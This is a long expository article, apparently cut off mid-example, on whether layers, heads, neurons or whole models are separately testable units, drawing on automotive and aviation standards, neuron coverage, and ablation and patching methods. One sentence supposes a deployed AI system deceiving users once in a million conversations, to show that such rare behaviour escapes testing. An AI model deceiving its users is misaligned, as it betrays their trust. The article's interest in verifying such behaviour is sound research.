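# What counts as a separately testable unit inside a neural network

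## What a unit test requires, and what a transformer is made of

Unit testing means running one small part of a program by itself and comparing its output with the expected output. Programmers on SAGE, the American air-defence system, worked this way in the 1950s. They checked each subprogram against its specification, then tested the assembled parts. Engineers still do this because any sizable program has too many possible inputs to try them all. They test the small parts thoroughly, test the connections between them, and infer from the results how the whole program will behave.

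A neural network is also a program, but nobody wrote its parts. A training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good enough. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, have proposed many candidates for parts, including layers, attention heads, neurons, circuits, and features. Whether any of these is a unit in the engineer's sense matters for safety, because developers could then reason from the parts to the whole network, as engineers do. Without such units, they need some other reason to trust the network.

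### What the standards mean by a unit

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), lists software units, components and hardware parts as "elements" of a system. According to the software-testing blog Coders Kitchen, ISO defines a unit as an "atomic level software component of the software architecture" that can undergo "stand-alone testing". The blog considers this the most precise definition of a unit in any of the main standards.

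According to Coders Kitchen, a unit is whatever lies at the lowest level of the software architecture, and the architect decides where that level is by dividing the design until it is detailed enough for someone to write the code. An "atomic" unit therefore need not be the smallest possible piece of code, although many programmers read the word that way and call every function a unit. One unit may be a single function or several functions in two files, and testing the two files separately does not fully test the unit.

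"Stand-alone" is the stricter word, meaning that the unit can be fully tested without any other part of the architecture. This is possible because the architect has already specified how data enters and leaves the unit (its interface) and what the unit should output (its requirements).

IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software, requires less of a unit. Johner Institute quotes its definition as a "software item that is not subdivided into other items", where an item is any identifiable part of a program. The definition does not mention testing. The manufacturer decides whether the system is all the software in the device or the software on each processor, and Medical Device HQ calls the terms "quite flexible". The procedure is much the same as for cars, since MathWorks's list of required activities puts unit verification directly before integration testing. But a single weight in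 a neural network would count as a unit under the IEC wording, because it is identifiable and undivided, so only the ISO wording can exclude anything.

Interpretability researchers use "unit" even more loosely. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define a unit as "a smaller part of a neural network that can have an independent meaning", and they count any single number computed from the network's input. They write the activation of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ as $f_k^{0:l}(x)$, so observing the neuron requires running every layer up to $l$ on the input $x$. A neuron may therefore have an independent meaning without being a unit in ISO's sense.

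### One small program, three levels of test

Consider a program that completes sentences of one kind. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should return "Mary". It has three functions:

- `find_names` takes a sentence and returns the names in it, in order: Mary, John, John.
- `pick_recipient` takes such a list and returns the name that occurs only once.
- `complete` takes the sentence, calls the other two functions in turn, and returns the answer.

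A unit test of `pick_recipient` takes a few lines of code. The tester supplies the list Mary, John, John and checks that the result is Mary, then supplies John, Mary, John and checks for Mary again. The rest of the program doesn't have to exist yet. Testing `complete` is harder because it calls the other two functions, so the tester has to replace them with stand-ins. A stub is a stand-in that returns a fixed answer. For example, a stub for `find_names` returns Mary, John, John whatever the sentence. A mock also checks the calls it receives, so the tester learns whether `complete` passed on the whole sentence or only half of it. The stand-ins have to be realistic. If the stub returns a list that the real `find_names` would never produce, the test only shows how `complete` handles input it will never receive.

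An integration test runs the real functions together. Suppose `find_names` was specified to return every capitalised word, and the programmer wrote it that way. It passes its unit tests, and so does `pick_recipient`. Together they fail, because the list is now When, Mary, John, John, and both When and Mary occur once. Each function meets its own specification, so testing them separately would not reveal the fault, which is in how they fit together.

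A system test runs the finished program on whole sentences without examining its internal parts, so it would reveal that something was wrong but not where.

Carmakers test at the same levels. ISO 26262 uses a "V-model" of development, in which engineers work down from requirements to units and then back up through successive tests. For software, the standard lists unit verification, then integration and verification, then testing of the embedded software. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) counts 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of which apply to units.

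The capitalised-word mistake is a broken contract. A contract is a specification in two halves: what a part assumes about its inputs, and what it then guarantees about its outputs. `pick_recipient` assumes a list in which exactly one name occurs once, and guarantees to return that name. For any other list it guarantees nothing. Formally, a part $f$ satisfies a contract with assumption $A_f$ and guarantee $G_f$ if, for every input $x$,

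$$A_f(x) \Rightarrow G_f(x, f(x)).$$

Now let a second part $g$ take the output of $f$ as its input. The two fit together if the guarantee of $f$ secures the assumption of $g$:

$$A_f(x) \text{ and } G_f(x,y) \Rightarrow A_g(y) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

If that holds and both parts satisfy their contracts, then $g$ delivers its guarantee on every input that $f$ permits, and we can know this without looking inside either part. The program failed because "returns every capitalised word" does not ensure "exactly one name occurs once". Correcting `find_names` is not enough, because "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to" contains three names that each occur once. `find_names` therefore also needs an assumption about the sentence.

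Passing tests are evidence, but not proof, that a part satisfies its contract, because the contract covers every permitted input and the tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried.

Chip makers sell parts on similar terms. A supplier often does not know which vehicle a microcontroller will go into, so it develops the part as what ISO 26262 calls a "safety element out of context". Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* pairs that term with "assumptions of use", the conditions under which a customer may use the component, and requires that all of them be verified.

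### Four conditions

The ISO definition and the practice around it yield four conditions, which serve as a working test for judging the parts of neural networks. No standard lists them in this form.

1. Boundary: where the part begins and ends does not depend on who draws the line.
2. Specification: there is a statement, made independently of watching the part run, of what it must output for each permitted input.
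3. Stand-alone execution: the part runs without the rest of the system, and behaves then as it behaves in place.
4. Composition: some rule carries results about the parts to a conclusion about the whole.

Software units meet the boundary condition even though an architect chose their boundaries, because that choice came before the code and shaped it. A second engineer with the same plan will find the same units. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes an architecture as a representation from which one can identify the building blocks, their boundaries and their interfaces. A neural network has a plan of this sort for its layers and attention heads, but not for whatever training has put inside them, so there the analyst has to choose the units and may choose wrongly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an analysis with mistaken assumptions about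 the basic units is bound to fail, such as a neuron-by-neuron study of a network whose information does not line up with single neurons.

A testable unit needs a specification because a test looks for errors, and ISO's vocabulary defines an error as a discrepancy between an observed value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. Without a specified value, there is no discrepancy to detect. Interpretability researchers often begin without a specification. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes "reverse engineering" as dividing the network into components and then trying to identify what each one does. A description reached this way may be accurate and useful, but researchers cannot use it to show that the component made a mistake, because they correct the description when the component does something unexpected.

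The other approach in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from a concept and searches for components that correspond to it. This is closer to having a specification in advance. But the search picks a component because it fits the concept on the inputs used, so those inputs cannot also be used to test it.

Descriptions written after the fact can also be too broad to fail a test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give a small example with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the three pets. A common check tests the description only on the pictures that activate the neuron, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score. A measure that also counts the pictures that don't activate it gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

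Any piece of a neural network can be run alone in a trivial sense, because it is arithmetic and will return numbers for whatever numbers it is given. The second half of the condition, supplying realistic inputs, is harder to meet. Anyone can write a realistic list of names for `pick_recipient`, but the input to an attention head is a set of vectors produced by the earlier layers, each hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and no one has written down which vectors are permitted. Researchers therefore usually leave the part where it is and interfere with its surroundings, by ablation (replacing some part's output with zero, an average or a value from another input) or by patching (copying in values from a different run). Both methods resemble stubs and have the same weakness.

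The requirement of composition comes from the reason for testing units, not from the ISO definition. Contracts supply one rule of composition, and probability can supply another. Ansys defines failures as independent when the probability that they occur together is the product of their separate probabilities. Two independent units that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together once in a million. If a single event can bring down both, or if one unit's failure causes the other's, the joint rate can be as high as one in a thousand. Separate tests of the two units would give the same results in either case.

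### What a transformer is made of

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises the vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token that might come next.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens in between. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both take their input from the stream and add their output to it rather than overwriting it. What a component adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later component adds its negative.

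Write $h_0$ for the initial vectors and $h_k$ for the stream after layer $k$. With $r$ numbering the attention heads in a layer, one layer does this:

$$h'_k = h_{k-1} + \sum_{r} \text{Head}_{k,r}(h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = h'_k + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k).$$

Over all $L$ layers the additions pile up into a single sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_{r} \text{Head}_{k,r}(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k) \Big).$$

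GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, is one of the models interpretability researchers have studied most. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its final stream is the sum of the initial vectors, 144 contributions from heads and 12 from MLPs.

An attention head moves information between token positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another measures how well they match, and a function called softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to one:

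$$A = \text{softmax}\big(Q^\top K / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the shorter vectors, often 64 or 128. The head averages the values with these weights, and one more matrix converts the result into an addition to the stream. As Elhage and her colleagues stress, where a head takes information from is separable from what information it moves. In the sentence about the drink, a head working at the final "to" might put most of its weight on the position of "Mary" and carry the name forward.

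The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that widens it, typically to four times the width of the residual stream. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width.

For heads in the same layer, the big sum is nearly a parts list, because they run in parallel and none receives another's output. Across layers, the term $\text{Head}_{k,r}(h_{k-1})$ depends on $h_{k-1}$, which is the sum of everything that came before. Removing one part can therefore change later terms, so the effects of removing parts don't add up even though the terms do. For example, suppose a stream holds a single number, starting at 1. Part A adds 2, making 3, and part B then adds the square of what it receives, which is 9, for a total of 12. Without A, B receives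 1 and adds 1, so the total is 2. Removing A lowers the total by 10, although A's own term was only 2.

The equations also omit layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block takes its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that for a fixed input this amounts to little more than multiplying the contributions by a number. That number changes with the input and depends on everything else in the stream.

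The boundaries are less clear inside the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and the seventeenth number in the vector need not stand for anything. Neurons in the MLP do not have this problem, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. But many are polysemantic, which means that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts.

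The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (separately readable pieces of information) than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. The residual stream certainly has few dimensions for the amount it carries. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, it carries output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, to another 100 times as many in the later layers.

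Two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. Three arrows, one for each of three features, can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A feature's reading is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and treating negative readings as zero gives the correct values. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the right features still show up, but at half strength. A tester who tried each feature alone would measure 1 every time, which is the wrong reading whenever two features occur together. As long as features rarely occur together, the network can represent a third feature with little error overall.

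### The running example

The sentence about Mary and John comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt names two people and then repeats one of them as the giver, and the model should continue with the other, the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) as a natural language behaviour simple enough to trace through GPT-2 small, and explained the model's performance with 26 attention heads.

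The task suits testing because the right answer is a single token that anyone can work out from the sentence, but the scoring needs care. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as correct when the model gives the indirect object a higher probability than the other name, so a model could pass while ranking a third word above both.

The choice of prompts also matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives a version that begins "When Mary and John", while the version in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) begins "When John and Mary". The answer to both is Mary, so a model that had only learned to repeat the first name would pass the first version and fail the second.

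*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI prompts at 79.7%. English grammar provides a specification for the whole network on this task, independent of the network itself, and the network violates it on about a fifth of the prompts. None of the 144 heads came with its own specification. An account of the heads that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour would also reproduce its wrong answers, and grammar alone would not determine which head, if any, was at fault.

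### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Being able to test a part alone doesn't guarantee that we learn anything about the whole when it passes. In the sentence-completing program, `find_names` and `pick_recipient` had clear boundaries and written specifications, ran alone, and passed their tests, but the program still failed.

Researchers can test a whole network even if it has no separately testable units. The 80% figure for GPT-2 small came from testing the whole model, and nobody needs to know what an attention head is to measure it. The figure is good evidence for prompts much like the tested ones.

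Its developers lose a way of reasoning beyond the inputs they tried. The loss is greatest for system-level behavioural claims, which are statements about what a whole deployed system does or will not do, such as how often it deceives users. Suppose a system deceives its user in one conversation in a million. A test of ten thousand conversations has about a 99% chance of finding no deception. An argument from well-tested parts might cover such a case, but it would need both a rule of composition and a specification of deception, which is much harder to write down than "Mary".

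Barez and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers cannot yet count on controlling a behaviour through an internal mechanism, even after identifying the mechanism and confirming that it causes the behaviour. Other components may compensate for a change to the mechanism, and an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. Barez and colleagues regard these problems as open challenges, not fundamental barriers.

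## The whole trained model as the smallest unit

Makers of cars and aircraft already have to show that products containing neural networks are safe enough to use. They mostly treat the whole trained model as one unit, write requirements for it, and test it from the outside.

### What the car standard loses

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked whether engineers could still apply each software requirement in ISO 26262 to a component trained on labelled examples. They counted 83 methods in the standard, including eight coding guidelines.

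They found two obstacles. First, the component often has no specification. Nobody can write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like, which is a large part of why engineers use machine learning to recognize pedestrians. Second, people can't read a trained network as they read code, so they can't inspect it for mistakes.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot serve as a specification, although it pairs inputs with correct outputs. It covers only its own examples, whereas a specification covers every permitted input, even if there are infinitely many. The examples may include few dangerous situations, which tend to be rare, and road conditions may change over time from those in the examples.

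To measure the damage, Salay and Czarnecki worked out what share of the standard's methods would survive each obstacle. They scored verification (checking a design or its code against the requirements, for example by inspection) separately from testing, which means running the software. Let $M$ be the standard's methods of one type (verification or testing), and $U$ the ones among them that engineers can still use. At a given risk level, the score is

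$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{m \in U} w_m}{\sum_{m \in M} w_m},$$

where the weight $w_m$ is 1 if the standard recommends method $m$ at that risk level and 2 if it highly recommends it. Suppose a risk level calls for three methods, two highly recommended and one recommended, and engineers lose one of the highly recommended ones. The score is then (2 + 1) / (2 + 2 + 1), or 0.6. The standard has four risk levels, and the published figures are averages over all four.

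| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The bottom row describes a black box with a good requirements document. Testing is almost unaffected, because testers only need to supply inputs and compare the outputs with the requirements. About three-quarters of the verification methods, by weight, become unusable, since many of them depend on understanding the implementation.

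The 0.97 counts the methods that engineers can still apply, regardless of how many faults those methods find in a network. It applies only when there is a specification, which a pedestrian detector doesn't fully have. Such a detector usually faces both obstacles at once, and the table has no row for that case.

Still, we can see from the scores why engineers stop at the whole model. Testing depends mainly on having a specification, and the whole model is the smallest part for which anyone can write even a partial one. Engineers can write a requirement about pedestrians in terms of camera images and detections, which are the model's inputs and outputs, but nobody knows how to write the corresponding requirement for an individual neuron.

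### How aviation draws the line

Aircraft engineers start from what the aircraft must do, divide that into requirements for each system and each piece of software, and trace the code back to those requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements because they can't interpret the weights. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, also warns that requirements derived this way may not fully describe what a trained model does.

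In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets requirements for what it calls the "AI/ML constituent". The applicant states what the constituent must do, how well and how safely it must do it, and how it connects to the rest of the system. The applicant also defines the conditions it has to handle, such as the range of brightness in a camera image. The paper also covers where the data came from, how good the labels are, whether the data represent the operating conditions, and how independent the test set is of the training set.

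SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a similar industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". The unit can therefore be larger than one model.

Such a constituent meets the four conditions fairly well. Engineers decide its boundary before training begins. It runs alone, on inputs that people can collect or make, such as photographs of runways. Its specification is weaker than a programmer would like, because it usually sets a level of performance over a range of conditions instead of an answer for every input. For composition, engineers can use the measured error rate in the safety assessment of the larger system, or in some cases use proofs about the network to prove something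 about that system. The error rate is reliable only to the extent that the test data match what the aircraft meets in service.

Regulators are cautious about using a whole trained model where its failure could cause serious harm. Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, with level A the most serious. The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and EASA will not at first accept machine learning at levels A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also won't let an applicant claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

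The American regulator, the FAA, has started from individual products. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes, which pilots can ignore. The function is level D. The case is unusually easy because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm that can supply an expected answer for any input.

The FAA prefers to evaluate the finished model rather than the process that produced it. It has described six characteristics for applicants to turn into requirements, including the model's precision, its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. An engineer can assess all of them from data and the model's inputs and outputs, without dividing the network into parts.

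Much of this is still in draft. *WG-114*, the page of the EUROCAE committee responsible for ED-324, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, six months later than the committee planned in 2025. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA also released a new draft of its concept paper in June 2026, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present.

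Outside aviation, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems "and their components". Testers following it choose their techniques according to the system's risks.

The draft aviation standard covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment. It excludes chat models because their developers also use other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. Even if the standard covered chat models, it would fit them poorly, because a chat model treated as one unit is too big to test thoroughly. Its permitted inputs include almost any text, so testing it is nearly the same job as testing the finished product.

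### Testing the code and testing what the model learned

Some developers of neural networks write unit tests in the ordinary sense. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects on GitHub and found that 68% had no unit tests. In a sample of 363 projects that had them, more than 70% of the tests covered layers or utility functions, such as the code that loads and reshapes data.

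The tests in the study, including those that cover layers, check code rather than the parts of a trained network. One runs a convolution layer, a common component of image models, and checks that the output is an array of shape 2 × 5 × 5 × 4. Others check that a value falls within a permitted range, that an optimiser computes the right gradients (the directions in which training should move the weights), or that the weights change during training. About half of the test files check inputs and outputs in this way, and 18% check that the code raises an error when it should. Wang and colleagues sorted the files with automatic classifiers that were right about 89% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

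These tests catch real faults. Wang and colleagues describe a user whose model for predicting match results reported zero loss and 100% accuracy from the start, with no error message. The user had applied softmax to a single number. Softmax outputs add up to one, so a single score of any size becomes 1. The loss computed from that 1 and the label was therefore zero. A unit test requiring the loss to be above zero would have exposed the mistake.

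The code for a layer has a specification because a person designed it. For example, an attention head's weights over positions must add up to one, and its output must have the same width as the residual stream. These requirements hold for any weights, including random ones. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights would pass every test of this kind, but it couldn't reliably complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tests of the code therefore can't show what the layer learned in training.

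Bugs in the code and errors in the model's answers also need different repairs. If the softmax code is wrong, a programmer changes a line and runs the same test again. When the code is right but the model prefers "John", the developer has no line to change and may instead collect more examples and train further. This can alter weights throughout the network, including those behind answers that were previously correct.

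Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller hardware, such as an aircraft's onboard computer. The conversion can change the model's outputs slightly, so engineers can compare the two versions input by input, using the original as the specification for the converted one. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that engineers must assess this match after integration, because they can't verify it on individual software or hardware items.

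### Neuron coverage

Programmers also ask how much of a program their tests have run. The simplest measure, statement coverage, is the share of lines that at least one test has run. It is of little use for a neural network, because nearly the same lines run on every input.

Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead. For a set of test inputs $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

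$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{\, n \in N : \phi_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T \,\}\big|}{|N|},$$

where $\phi_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this as the network version of statement coverage. It gives a form suited to ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative: a neuron counts as covered once its value is positive, so the threshold is zero.

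A very small network shows what the number can miss. Suppose it should return the larger of two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b).$$

Adding them gives the right answer every time. But suppose training went slightly wrong, and the network outputs $y = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + 2h_2$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the neurons take the values 2 and 1, and the output is 3, which is correct. Both neurons were active, so this single passing test gives 100% neuron coverage. But with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the same network returns 6, which is wrong.

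Software engineers have a stricter measure for critical code, called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Take a program that brakes if there is an obstacle and the car is moving. The tester must show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the other stays fixed. Youcheng Sun, Xiaowei Huang and Daniel Kroening adapted this to neural networks in 2018, treating a neuron in one layer as the condition and a neuron in the next layer as the decision. Their sign-sign criterion asks for two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, such that:

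- the condition neuron is positive on one input and not on the other;
- every other neuron in its layer keeps the same sign;
- the decision neuron changes sign.

Three further variants replace a change of sign with a large enough change in value, for the condition, the decision or both.

The small network shows why this can help. Its output is always positive, so this example uses the variant in which the condition changes sign and the decision changes value, with $h_1$ as the condition. One of the two test inputs must now switch $h_1$ off, so $b$ is at least as large as $a$ on that input. The network returns $2b$ on every such input, so the tester will see a wrong answer. The tester can recognise it as wrong only because somebody specified "the larger number", since the coverage criterion doesn't supply an expected output.

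DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, tests networks without needing expected outputs. It takes several networks trained for the same job and searches for inputs that make them disagree while also activating neurons that earlier inputs did not. If an image has only one correct label and two classifiers label it differently, at least one of them is wrong. The method can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

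The case for neuron coverage is that it can distinguish between test sets when code coverage can't. Pei and colleagues ran the full MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits through three networks and measured neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%. Low coverage is a reasonable warning sign because a ReLU neuron that stays at zero contributes nothing to the output, so tests that never make it positive don't check the weights that carry its signal forward.

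High coverage is much harder to interpret. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs produced nearly 100% neuron coverage, and adds that networks can still misbehave on unusual inputs after coverage is complete. This differs greatly from the MNIST figures, but coverage varies a lot with the network, the inputs and the threshold, which also makes it hard to set a pass mark.

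Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the assumption behind neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified standard methods for generating misleading inputs to also raise neuron coverage. The resulting test sets had higher coverage but found fewer defects. Their inputs also looked less natural and pushed the networks' predictions towards particular classes. These results count against using coverage as a target, though low coverage can still indicate that there are neurons no test has reached.

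Researchers have kept looking for better criteria. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys the field, which now includes measures based on cause and effect between neurons and on how unusual an input is for the network.

Language models add another difficulty because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated kinds of input. If a neuron responds to both legal phrases and the names of fish, one sentence about salmon covers it but leaves its response to contracts untested. A line of code can also behave differently on different inputs, but a programmer can usually read the line and see which cases to try.

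## Isolating a part: ablation and patching as test harnesses

In programming, a test harness is the code that supplies a unit's inputs and stubs and checks its output. Writing one for an attention head requires knowing which vectors the head should receive, so researchers instead ablate or patch parts of the running network and measure the effect on the final answer.

Ablating a head reverses the software test, which keeps `pick_recipient` and replaces the rest of the program. The researcher replaces the head and leaves the rest of the network in place. The software test checks whether the function returned the right name. Ablation measures how much the network's answer depends on the head, but not whether the head's output was right.

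### What to put in the gap

The researcher has to replace the head's output with something, and each choice involves an assumption about the rest of the network. Suppose a head always adds about 5 to one coordinate of the residual stream, with 6 when the answer is the first name in the sentence and 4 when it is the second.

Zero ablation replaces the output with 0 and treats that as "no information", but activations of zero have no special meaning, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). If a head always added about 5 during training, later layers learned to work with that 5 present. Removing it may ruin the answer even if nothing uses the difference between 4 and 6.

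Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many prompts, which is 5 here. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes the information that varies between prompts. It assumes that the network can handle a value of 5, which this head never produces.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, so the replacement is a value the head actually produces, such as 4 or 6. This assumes that an output from one prompt makes sense when inserted into the model's computation on another.

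*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists projects that used each of these replacement values, and cites an argument that zeros and means both push a model's activations too far from values they could actually take. The choice can change the result, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that it may even change which circuit a researcher finds for the same model and task.

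Resample ablation is one use of activation patching, which takes three runs. For the sentence about the drink, they could go like this:

1. Run the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink and the answer is Mary, and save every activation.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink and the answer is John, and save those too.
3. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite the chosen part's activation with its value from the other run.

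A common measure is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". If this difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one, and +1 on the corrupted prompt with one patched head, the patch has restored four of the six points lost to the corruption.

The pair of prompts determines what the test can detect. Both prompts here call for a name, so patching will miss any part whose function is to make the next word a name. Heimersheim and Nanda list several other ways to corrupt an IOI prompt, such as swapping the order of the names or introducing a third name, and each traces different information. They also stress that the results apply only to the kinds of prompts tested.

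### Necessary and sufficient

Patching can go in either direction. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether a part is necessary, in which case the behaviour should break. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Two tiny networks show how ablation and patching can mislead. Each has two parts, whose outputs $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in the clean run. Removing a part sets its output to 0. One network returns the larger of $a$ and $b$, and the other returns the smaller.

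| $a$ | $b$ | $\max(a,b)$ | $\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the max network, removing $a$ or $b$ alone changes nothing, but removing both takes the output to 0. A researcher who removed them one at a time would conclude that the network needs neither. In the min network, removing either part takes the output from 1 to 0, so each looks solely responsible. The two drops add up to 2, although the original output was only 1.

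Denoising starts from the bottom row. Restoring either part of the max network brings back the full output, but restoring only one part of the min network does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend noising to find parts that work together, like those in the min network, and denoising to find parts that can replace each other.

Automated searches can go wrong in the same way. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that restores parts one at a time and leaves each one restored. In the min network, restoring $a$ first doesn't change the output, so the search rules $a$ out. Restoring $b$ next raises the output to 1, and the search attributes the whole effect to $b$. If it restored $b$ first, it would attribute the whole effect to $a$.

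Testing parts one at a time is reliable only if removing a part has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this condition often fails in transformers, where heads interact through the residual stream and later parts can make up for a removed one. Testing groups of heads would help, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible groups.

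Restoring a component's value can also be sufficient to recover an answer without testing the earlier components that produced the value. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". In a corrupted run on two random words, restoring the neuron's value is enough to bring back "Prize", but the researcher saved that value from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". This is like replacing `pick_recipient` with a stub that returns "Mary", which makes the program print the right answer without testing `pick_recipient`.

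A fairer test of sufficiency runs the chosen parts on the clean prompt and corrupts everything else. The chosen parts then have to compute their outputs, while the rest of the network acts as the stubs. This is the closest patching comes to a software harness. Preserving the behaviour usually requires a group of parts.

### Values the network never produces

Stubs have to be realistic, and patched activations often aren't, because patching can combine values that can't occur together. For example, copying the month from 15 February into 31 January gives 31 February, which is impossible even though both values came from real dates.

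Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching can combine natural activations into an unnatural one. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, about 41% farther than the disc's edge. With enough patches, some combination will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In such a box, the coordinates vary independently, so every combination stays inside.

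Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in trained networks, and all three common methods they tried produced states that differed from the natural ones.

Some of these differences are harmless. If the next layer multiplies a direction by zero, an unusual value along that direction has no effect. Grant and colleagues call other differences pernicious because they activate pathways that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. The patch may then produce the expected answer through one of those pathways.

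Copying a whole state avoids impossible combinations within that state. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that the copied state can still be inconsistent with the states around it, which come from a different prompt.

### The dispute over illusory mechanisms

Researchers often want to patch less than a whole head or layer, because a network may store a piece of information along a direction that mixes many neurons. Given a direction $v$ of length one, they patch from state $h'$ into state $h$ like this:

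$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\, v.$$

To find $v$, they can use distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction until the patch changes the answer as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that subspace patching can find a mechanism the network doesn't use. Their smallest example takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which adds up to $x$. The first value doesn't affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0, so the network computes its output using the third.

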